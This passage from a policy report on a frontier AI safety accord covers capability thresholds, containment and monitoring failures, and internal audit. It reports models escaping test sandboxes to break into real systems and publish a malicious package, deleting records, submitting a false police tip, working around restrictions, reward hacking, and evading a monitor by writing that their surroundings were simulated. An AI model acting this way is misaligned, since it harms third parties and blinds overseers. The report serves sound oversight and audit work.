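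The programme ran for 39 sessions. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. This is the cautious way to analyse a trial because it stops the keenest participants from distorting the comparison. Four members of the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, although this gap fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

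The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all, since the plausible range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. It can't support firm conclusions about the far more capable models of late 2026. It also covered only biology. There is much less evidence about chemistry, which is easy to overlook because companies tend to group chemical and biological weapons in a single threshold.

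Anthropic has since applied its own thresholds to two newer models. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, the company treats that model as reaching the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

The judgement on Opus 5.5 changed little in practice, because the policy already required Anthropic to maintain the protections for that threshold. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 mattered more, because if the model had crossed the relevant threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more uses and prepare recommendations for policymakers on how to spot the most likely threats.

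Nobody should test the higher threshold the way Hong and colleagues tested novices, because a trial would need well-funded teams of recent PhDs to try to develop novel weapons, with and without a world-leading specialist. Anthropic therefore has to combine results on harmless tasks with expert opinion. Two careful groups could disagree about the same results, so an auditor should ask for the reasoning and any dissenting opinions as well as the conclusion.

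### How the testing goes wrong

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. AI Security Institute figures from April 2026 show Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeding on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The same model was the first to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step hacking test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten. The institute then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, which it expected to stay useful for longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show whether the next one is more dangerous, so a company that relied on it could truthfully report no increase in the score even if the danger had grown.

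Test results often come too late to affect training. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety document for the finished model four days later, on 17 November. That may be enough time to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but not to train the model differently. The novice trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

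Testing earlier would help, but half-trained models follow instructions poorly, so testers may underestimate their capabilities. The best compromise is probably to run quick tests throughout training and save the expensive ones for when a quick test shows a sharp rise in capability. A company could show an auditor that it did this by keeping dated results for several intermediate versions of a model.

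Companies also change their thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy, and the current version has only a much higher threshold for automated research. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was no longer close to a threshold, although the model itself had not changed. A rewrite on that scale must have been under way before 10 February, so it was hardly a reaction to one result. Anthropic also publishes its changes and the reasons for them, which makes such criticism possible.

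The revisions continued in May, when Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons to make it "better track the threat model of concern". It applied the new threshold to Mythos 5.2 six months later. The new threshold may well be better. Anthropic had admitted in February that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, and keeping a vague threshold just because it is old would be foolish. A company that wants outsiders to believe its results could judge each model against both the old and the new wording for a year after a change.

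Anthropic also no longer chooses its tests in advance. It argues that a test chosen long before it is used may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm, which is reasonable given how quickly tests stop being useful. But the company now chooses, runs and interprets the tests after it has a model to sell, which makes outside checks on them more important.

### Can tests catch a sudden jump?

This layer relies on models approaching a threshold slowly enough for someone to notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

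A test with a long chain of steps can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that a range has 32 steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will solve the range in about 3% of its runs. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will solve the range in about 72%. This may explain the apparent jump on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every run it finished. Irregular's results fit this explanation, because the gap between the same two models on shorter and more varied challenges was large but not total. The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

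Companies can get earlier warning by recording how many steps of a test a model completes, as well as whether it finishes. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, which was reason to expect that later models would finish regularly.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle, measured by how long a human expert would take, doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a company tests every six months, the tasks its model can handle would become about 1.7 times as long between tests at the slower rate and about 2.4 times as long at the faster one. A safety margin based on the slower rate would then be too small if the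 faster rate held.

A company also cannot avoid a jump in hacking skill by leaving hacking out of the training. The institute sees this skill as increasingly a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Any large improvement in a general-purpose model is therefore a reason to test it again.

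In its 2024 review, Anthropic argued that the lack of a precise safety margin posed minimal risk for the time being, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It had previously aimed to leave a sixfold margin in training effort between a tested model and a dangerous one, but found that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. It accepted that it might need such predictions later. Its argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts over the past year.

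It is better for companies to act before the evidence is conclusive. During early testing of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it prepared stronger safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic similarly promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the company's research threshold. This approach works if a company starts to worry one model too early, but it fails if a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests. The only protection then is whatever the company already had in place while the model was training.

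## First layer: watching what models do and keeping them out of other systems

A company learns from capability tests whether its model could break into a network. The rest of the accord's first layer deals with whether a model does so without anyone intending it. To keep their promise about hacking, the signatories have to monitor how their models behave and contain them with barriers that limit what a model can reach however it behaves. In 2026, models misbehaved and barriers failed at several companies, and the companies' own reports on those failures are the clearest evidence of what monitoring and containment require.

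### What a company needs

To contain a model, engineers first limit its access to the tools and connections its task requires. They usually run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A model practising on a fake network there should have no route to a real one.

The company also needs transcripts, which are records of the commands the model ran, the connections it made and the reasoning it wrote down. A large developer produces too many for people to read, so software scans them and passes the suspicious ones to staff. If the software runs while the model is working, it can block an action, end the run and alert someone, but if it runs a month later, the company can only find out what went wrong.

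When a model gets into someone else's system, the company has to tell the owner, who may have no other way of finding out.

These measures back each other up. If a company relies on only one of them, a single mistake is enough to cause an incident. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the way engineers had set up each test environment.

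### Break-ins during hacking tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's working systems. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so checking the environment's settings beforehand would not have stopped them.

The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all hacking evaluations the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They notified the affected organisations on Monday, although they could not reach one at first, and published their account on 30 July.

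Anthropic published quickly, a week after its first search, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had held the evidence for about three months without anyone looking at it. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

All three incidents took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. Each model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company and was told that it had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package,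 and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The July search had missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They also found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September Anthropic reported that it had since searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by a Claude model, which found no further case as serious as these four. Anthropic also disclosed in the September report that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, a fact it had omitted from its July account.

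The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported it on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did for hacking tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. No barrier failed, because the institute was relying on the model to stay within the exercise. The institute has since changed its practice. Outside testers can evidently cause incidents themselves, and under the accord more of them will handle unreleased models.

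In September, OpenAI also confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

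Counting Meta, three of the six signatories had reported failures before they signed. The other three, Google, Nvidia and xAI, do not necessarily have better controls, because a company that has never searched its transcripts could honestly report no failures. Anthropic knew of no break-ins of its own until it looked for them.

### A false tip and twenty visa applications

On 9 October, ten days after the signing, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more incidents on real websites. Claude models had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and got round limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. Anthropic considered these incidents much less severe than the break-ins and said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

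One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

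*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another model submitted visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.

| What happened | When | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
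| Three break-ins during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach at first |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Probably late September | 7 October |

In each case, Anthropic took much longer to find the incident than to tell those affected. The government's task force responded to the October report by demanding that companies disclose incidents immediately, but a company has to find an incident before it can disclose it. For the Philadelphia police, faster detection would have cut the delay by about ten weeks, and faster notice by only a week or two.

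The timing of the visa applications is especially awkward for Anthropic because 19 of the 20 were submitted in August, while the company was tightening its controls in response to the July discoveries. Most of that work concerned hacking tests, where the serious break-ins had occurred. A model filling in web forms looked much less dangerous, and for weeks nobody noticed what it was doing.

It is fair to call the harm "minimal," but Anthropic's controls did little to limit it. The tip went no further because the police site had marked it as spam. A more convincing false tip might have wasted days of detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto a real person.

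Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is changing its training to make this less common. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and Сизов adds that the ban will last until the company is confident it can control its agents. The ban protects outsiders immediately but makes the tests less realistic. Customers will still use Claude on the live web, so at some point Anthropic will have to test it there or on very good copies of real sites.

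### One case against the accord's wording

The Mythos 5 break-in happened before the accord existed, so it didn't violate the accord, but the same incident would now. Anthropic intended the model to attack a fictional company, and it entered a real company's systems, which is access "in unintended ways" on any sensible reading. The faulty environment was Irregular's, but that wouldn't excuse Anthropic, because the promise covers what a company's models do wherever they run.

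An auditor would then ask which controls had failed and what evidence would show that Anthropic had repaired them.

| Control | What happened | Evidence of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | A setup error left the internet open | Dated connection checks before every test, and the auditor's own attempts to connect out |
| Instructions | They did not state which systems were off limits | Current instructions that name the permitted targets |
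| Records | The transcript survived, but the July search missed others | A complete list of test runs, checked against records of computer use |
| Review | Anthropic usually scanned only a sample, after the event | The share of runs it scans now, and how soon |
| Alerts and shutdown | Nothing stopped the run | Logs from a staged escape, with the times of the block and of the human response |
| Notice | Anthropic began contacting organisations three days after finding the incident | Dates of discovery and notice for every later incident |

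The most important failure was the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But isolation alone was not enough at OpenAI, whose environment was sealed. Live monitoring would have limited the damage in both cases. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so someone would have had plenty of time to respond to an alarm.

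Anthropic has since built software that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Testers should also write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. If the model was told "You do not have internet access" instead, the open connection makes that statement false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

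Anthropic tested its monitoring on the old transcripts. The live software caught the behaviour reliably. A slower system, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The live software's results are encouraging, but the engineers knew what kind of incident they were trying to catch. An auditor should stage a few incidents that the engineers have not seen.

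Anthropic stated in September that it had notified all affected parties. An auditor should also check whether those parties included the owners of the other 14 systems that installed the package.

### What "alignment" can mean to an auditor

Nobody can audit the claim that a model is aligned, because it covers everything the model might ever do, so companies have to make a narrower claim. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued only that its models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report expressly excluded milder faults such as flattering the user. Another Anthropic study was narrower still, covering only acts that a tester can count, such as altering records, hiding a change to code or mislabelling a transcript.

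Claims about how a model behaves on a test are the easiest to check. After the summer, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but 30% is still alarming. It is hard to know what the result means for the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

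Training can also improve a score without improving much else. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and measured their misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It reduced misbehaviour on one test to about zero, even though the model had not been trained on that test. Auditors should therefore keep some tests secret and, when a model scores well, ask what the company trained it on.

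Claims that a behaviour is gone need the same caution. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that it has fully removed the misalignment behind earlier models' attempts at blackmail in tests. Even if that is true, it did not guarantee that models wouldn't break into systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the summer's incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

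Incident rates from actual use avoid some of these problems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but a model that produced ten million responses a day could stay below the first and still circumvent restrictions nearly a thousand times daily. The rates also include only what the monitoring caught, and the failure to flag the Mythos 5 transcript shows that monitoring can miss a serious case.

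Rates also vary widely with circumstances. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models and the institute counted a wider range of actions and always left internet access on. But a company could quote either as the rate at which its models misbehave in hacking tests. At the lower rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of revealing at least one break-in.

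Claims about what a model intends are the hardest to check. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, because the model had written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system from the same evidence.

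Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased in favour of finishing the task. It also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. An auditor can report with confidence how often a model continued after researchers changed the evidence, but nobody can certify with current methods that it meant no harm.

### Watching alignment during training

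A model is easiest to correct while it is still training. It learns partly by practising tasks and receiving a reward for success, and it sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it had apparently picked up from other tasks. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In practice, the accord's wording should mean that someone watches the model, sees problems and acts on them, as happened here.

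By spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

To find out how much harm such tasks do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed ones. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of the company's public models. This is strong evidence that flawed practice tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause. It also gives auditors something concrete to inspect, since they can't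 look up a model's intentions. They can count how many tasks the company flagged and how many it repaired, and check who overruled the warnings.

They should also ask whether any training runs accidentally rewarded models based on their written reasoning, as Anthropic discovered some of its own had. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to whoever checks it, and much of the monitoring depends on reading that reasoning.

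### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

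OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases address the danger to customers but not what the models do before release. Anthropic addressed this more directly, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back.

If a company keeps a worrying model in-house, criminals can't buy access to it, and the company can switch it off without cutting off customers. But staff may give it access to the company's own code and computers, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it misbehaves. It may also have fewer safeguards than a model on sale. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it reported in July. The models involved were running without those filters, as is usual in capability tests.

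One of those models was the unreleased research model that stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic cited that as a reason for cautious optimism about its newer models. When researchers later reran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, although much of this monitoring happens after the agents have acted. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. To check what these protections cover, an auditor would need a list of every model running inside the company, including unreleased ones, showing which systems each model can access and how it is monitored.

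## Second layer: an internal team that checks the controls

An engineer who builds a monitor to catch escaping models shouldn't be the only person who checks it, even though they know best how it works. If the engineer never imagined a model leaving messages on a public wiki, neither the monitor nor the engineer's own tests will cover it. The engineer probably also has a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the same problem with tests of models. The people who run the tests are often the people who developed the model, and because they have strong incentives to release it quickly, they may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

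### The three lines model

Banks separate these jobs using a standard approach called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would do each job at an AI company.

| Line | Job | Who does it at an AI company | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers | Technology or science chief |
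| Risk oversight | Advise the operating teams, watch them and challenge them | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board |
| Internal audit | Check the work of both | A separate audit department | The board, usually its audit committee |

"Internal audit" here means a department with this place in the company, not any audit that insiders carry out. The department exists because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. If a chief risk officer tells the directors that a model is unlikely to escape, the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate, and might report that the method behind it is flawed.

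The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, which left out anyone who didn't know the model, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, with several studies linking it to stronger controls and less fraud.

Critics object that risk staff are too close to the people who make the money, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may see only what those people choose to show them. They also warn of a false sense of security because, in a line Schuett quotes, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The accord's four layers could have the same weakness, since the people in each layer could assume that another layer had caught the problem.

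### Which line the accord's team belongs to

The signatories didn't say whether the team does risk oversight, does internal audit, or runs the controls itself, and their wording partly fits each. The team has to make sure that problems get fixed, which sounds like risk oversight, because an internal auditor who told engineers how to repair a monitor would later have to judge their own advice. But the team's findings go to a board committee, as an internal auditor's would. In the December commitments, which Stan lists, the team's job is "to monitor model safety", and that could describe the engineers who run the controls.

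The best choice depends on what a company already has. OpenAI and Anthropic employ plenty of people who build controls and advise on them, but neither seemed to have an internal audit department as of 2024, according to Schuett. A team that reported to directors would add more at these companies than another group of safety researchers. The big technology companies do have internal auditors, but those auditors have tended to neglect the risks that AI poses to society. In an earlier paper, Schuett recommends that such companies put AI specialists inside the existing audit department rather than create a separate AI risk team, which may leave people less sure who is responsible. The December deadline to "form" a team pushes companies towards creating a separate one.

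### The team's work, step by step

The team starts by listing every control and finding out who owns it. This can be surprisingly hard, because two groups may each believe that the other looks after a control. Each entry needs one named person, since shared responsibility is easy to pass on. The team then writes down what "operating as intended" means for that control and how to test it. An invented list might begin like this:

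| Control | Owner | "Operating as intended" | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test network | Head of test infrastructure | No test machine can reach an outside address | Try to connect out from every machine |
| Escape monitor | Head of monitoring | Catches at least 90% of escape attempts | Plant fake attempts |
| Alarm review | Duty manager | A person opens every alarm within 30 minutes | Check 50 alarms, including some from nights and weekends |
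| Access to unreleased models | Head of security | Only approved staff can run them | Compare accounts with the approved list |

The team should settle the definitions before it tests anything, or it will be tempted to decide that whatever the control did was what the company intended. The owner can propose a standard, but the team must be able to reject one that is too easy.

Testing a control means trying it, not reading the policy that describes it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known flaws in its software.

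When a control fails, the team records what happened and agrees on a repair date with the control's owner. It should also log faults fixed within the hour, because a control that breaks every week is bad even if each repair is quick. After the repair, the team tests again with new cases, since an engineer can easily make a monitor recognise the exact events it missed last time. The report to the directors can be short, because they mainly need to know which controls failed, which repairs are overdue and which controls nobody has tested yet.

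Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues use an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between yearly reviews. They consider yearly reviews suitable for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a launch. For fast-changing controls, they suggest reviews every three or six months after a serious incident, as well as quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. More frequent reviews take time from the safety staff who are supposed to be fixing things. Automatic checks take up much less staff time, and a company can test whether a network is sealed before every run.

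### An illustration: 184 catches out of 200

Suppose the team plants 200 fake escape attempts over a month without warning the monitoring staff, and the monitor catches 184 of them. That is 92%, above the 90% in the invented list.

Another batch of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the result. The Wilson method, which works better for rates close to 100%, gives an interval of about 87% to 95%. The monitor's true rate for events like these could therefore be below 90%, so the team can't yet be confident that the monitor meets the standard. The team would need to see the same catch rate on about 870 events to be confident.

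An average can also hide a serious weakness. The 200 events might be 20 versions each of ten kinds of escape. If the monitor caught every event of nine kinds but only four of the 20 in the tenth, the total would still be 184. A model that used the tenth method would get past the monitor four times out of five, so the team should report the result for each kind separately. But 20 events per kind is very few. Even if the repaired monitor caught 20 new events out of 20, it might still miss about one in seven.

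The interval also covers only the kinds of event the team planted. Anthropic's slower monitor missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. A team would have found this weakness in advance only if someone had thought to plant a similar event. If half of all real escape attempts were of kinds nobody planted, and the monitor caught 30% of those, its real catch rate would be 61%, even though its test result would still be 92%. Planting more events of the same kinds would narrow the interval but wouldn't bring it closer to 61%.

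The team can reduce this problem but not remove it. It can copy incidents from other companies, or ask people who have never seen the monitor to invent attacks. It can also read a random sample of transcripts that the monitor passed as harmless, which might turn up something nobody had imagined. But a sample can easily miss rare incidents. If the team read 1,000 transcripts and found nothing, the true rate of missed incidents could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

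A catch rate of 92% is also less reassuring when attempts are frequent. If models made 50 real attempts in a year and each had an 8% chance of going undetected, the monitor would miss about four, and the chance of missing at least one would be over 98%. A catch only means that an alarm went off, so the team still has to check whether anyone responded to the 184 alarms.

### Warnings at OpenAI

Sometimes staff find a fault and the company does not act on it. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said the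 company added no safeguards afterwards, according to a Chinese summary of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

The newspaper saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. Acting on it might not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Better monitoring could at least have shortened the incident.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said the company had kept updating its safety work as models improved but recognised that it had to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. According to 杨's summary, he did not dispute the email exchange.

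Other staff had been complaining for years about a different danger, that outsiders could steal the company's secrets. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the models' weights. Asked about the claim that management had not acted, another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job".

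These employees took their concerns to the board as well as to executives, and some still concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The accord relies heavily on getting reports to directors, and these employees' experience suggests that this may not be enough. Directors also need to respond, and they could be required to record what they decided about each serious warning and why.

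By early October, OpenAI had also fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

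The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that former colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts, and are "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, particularly after the October arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. It could protect them and still tell safety staff in writing what they may share, and with whom.

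### Reporting lines, money and the power to stop a launch

A team that reports to the head of product will have trouble delaying a product. According to 杨, OpenAI staff say Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make most of its everyday security decisions. If the new team answered to either of them, it would be checking its own boss's decisions. The team should report to directors, who should also have the power to hire and dismiss its head.

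Directors should set the budget too, because an executive who can't overrule the team can still leave it understaffed. Schuett warns that executives often still find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that AI companies have strong reasons to rush an audit before a release. Team members who hope to return to a product group may also be lenient with that group. Members who came from a product group may have to check controls they designed, so Gomez and colleagues mention a cooling-off period before staff audit their former work.

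The hardest choice is whether to let the team stop a launch. If it can only advise, it is in much the same position as the two employees who sent the emails. If it had a full veto, it would share responsibility for every launch it allowed, and it could hardly be impartial if one went wrong. A better arrangement would let the team hold a launch for a few days until the directors decided. Anyone who wanted to go ahead against its advice would have to say so in writing and sign it.

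Executives will dislike even that, and it could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. How much delay is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is, and that is part of what the team is trying to find out.

Staff outside the team also need a way to reach it. Schuett suggests using internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, although this isn't one of its usual jobs. An engineer could then report a concern to someone independent of management without taking secrets outside the company. This works only if staff trust it, so the company should let them report anonymously and forbid managers from trying to identify them.

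### What the six companies have

The December commitments don't name any company's team or say who will lead it. The companies already have some groups that do part of this work, though the best descriptions of them are a few years old.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is probably the closest example of such a team. Schuett describes it as explicitly mandated to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. It checks Anthropic's methods for training models, but the accord's team would also have to check whether anyone responds to alarms in the middle of the night.

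Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which mostly upheld the company's ethical principles. Google's parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit department that could take on the new checks. According to 杨, Google had also disclosed that a model left its test environment and attacked other systems, which brings the number of signatories with reported failures to four. Google may therefore need the internal team more than its record suggested.

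Meta could probably also build on existing internal auditors, since Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have them. Much less is known about Nvidia and xAI. Schuett's 2022 paper leaves out hardware companies and was published before xAI existed.

OpenAI has the most groups responsible for safety. Its Preparedness team deals with catastrophic risks, and its Safety Advisory Group draws members from across the company. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council because all three oversee safety. An employee with an urgent concern might not know which of them to approach.

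OpenAI has also assigned more people to work on the controls. AsiaOne reports that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, and that he has since taken charge of an initiative to secure its internal systems. Because Sottiaux also oversees product development, someone who doesn't work for him will have to check what those engineers build.

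## Third layer: choosing an external auditor

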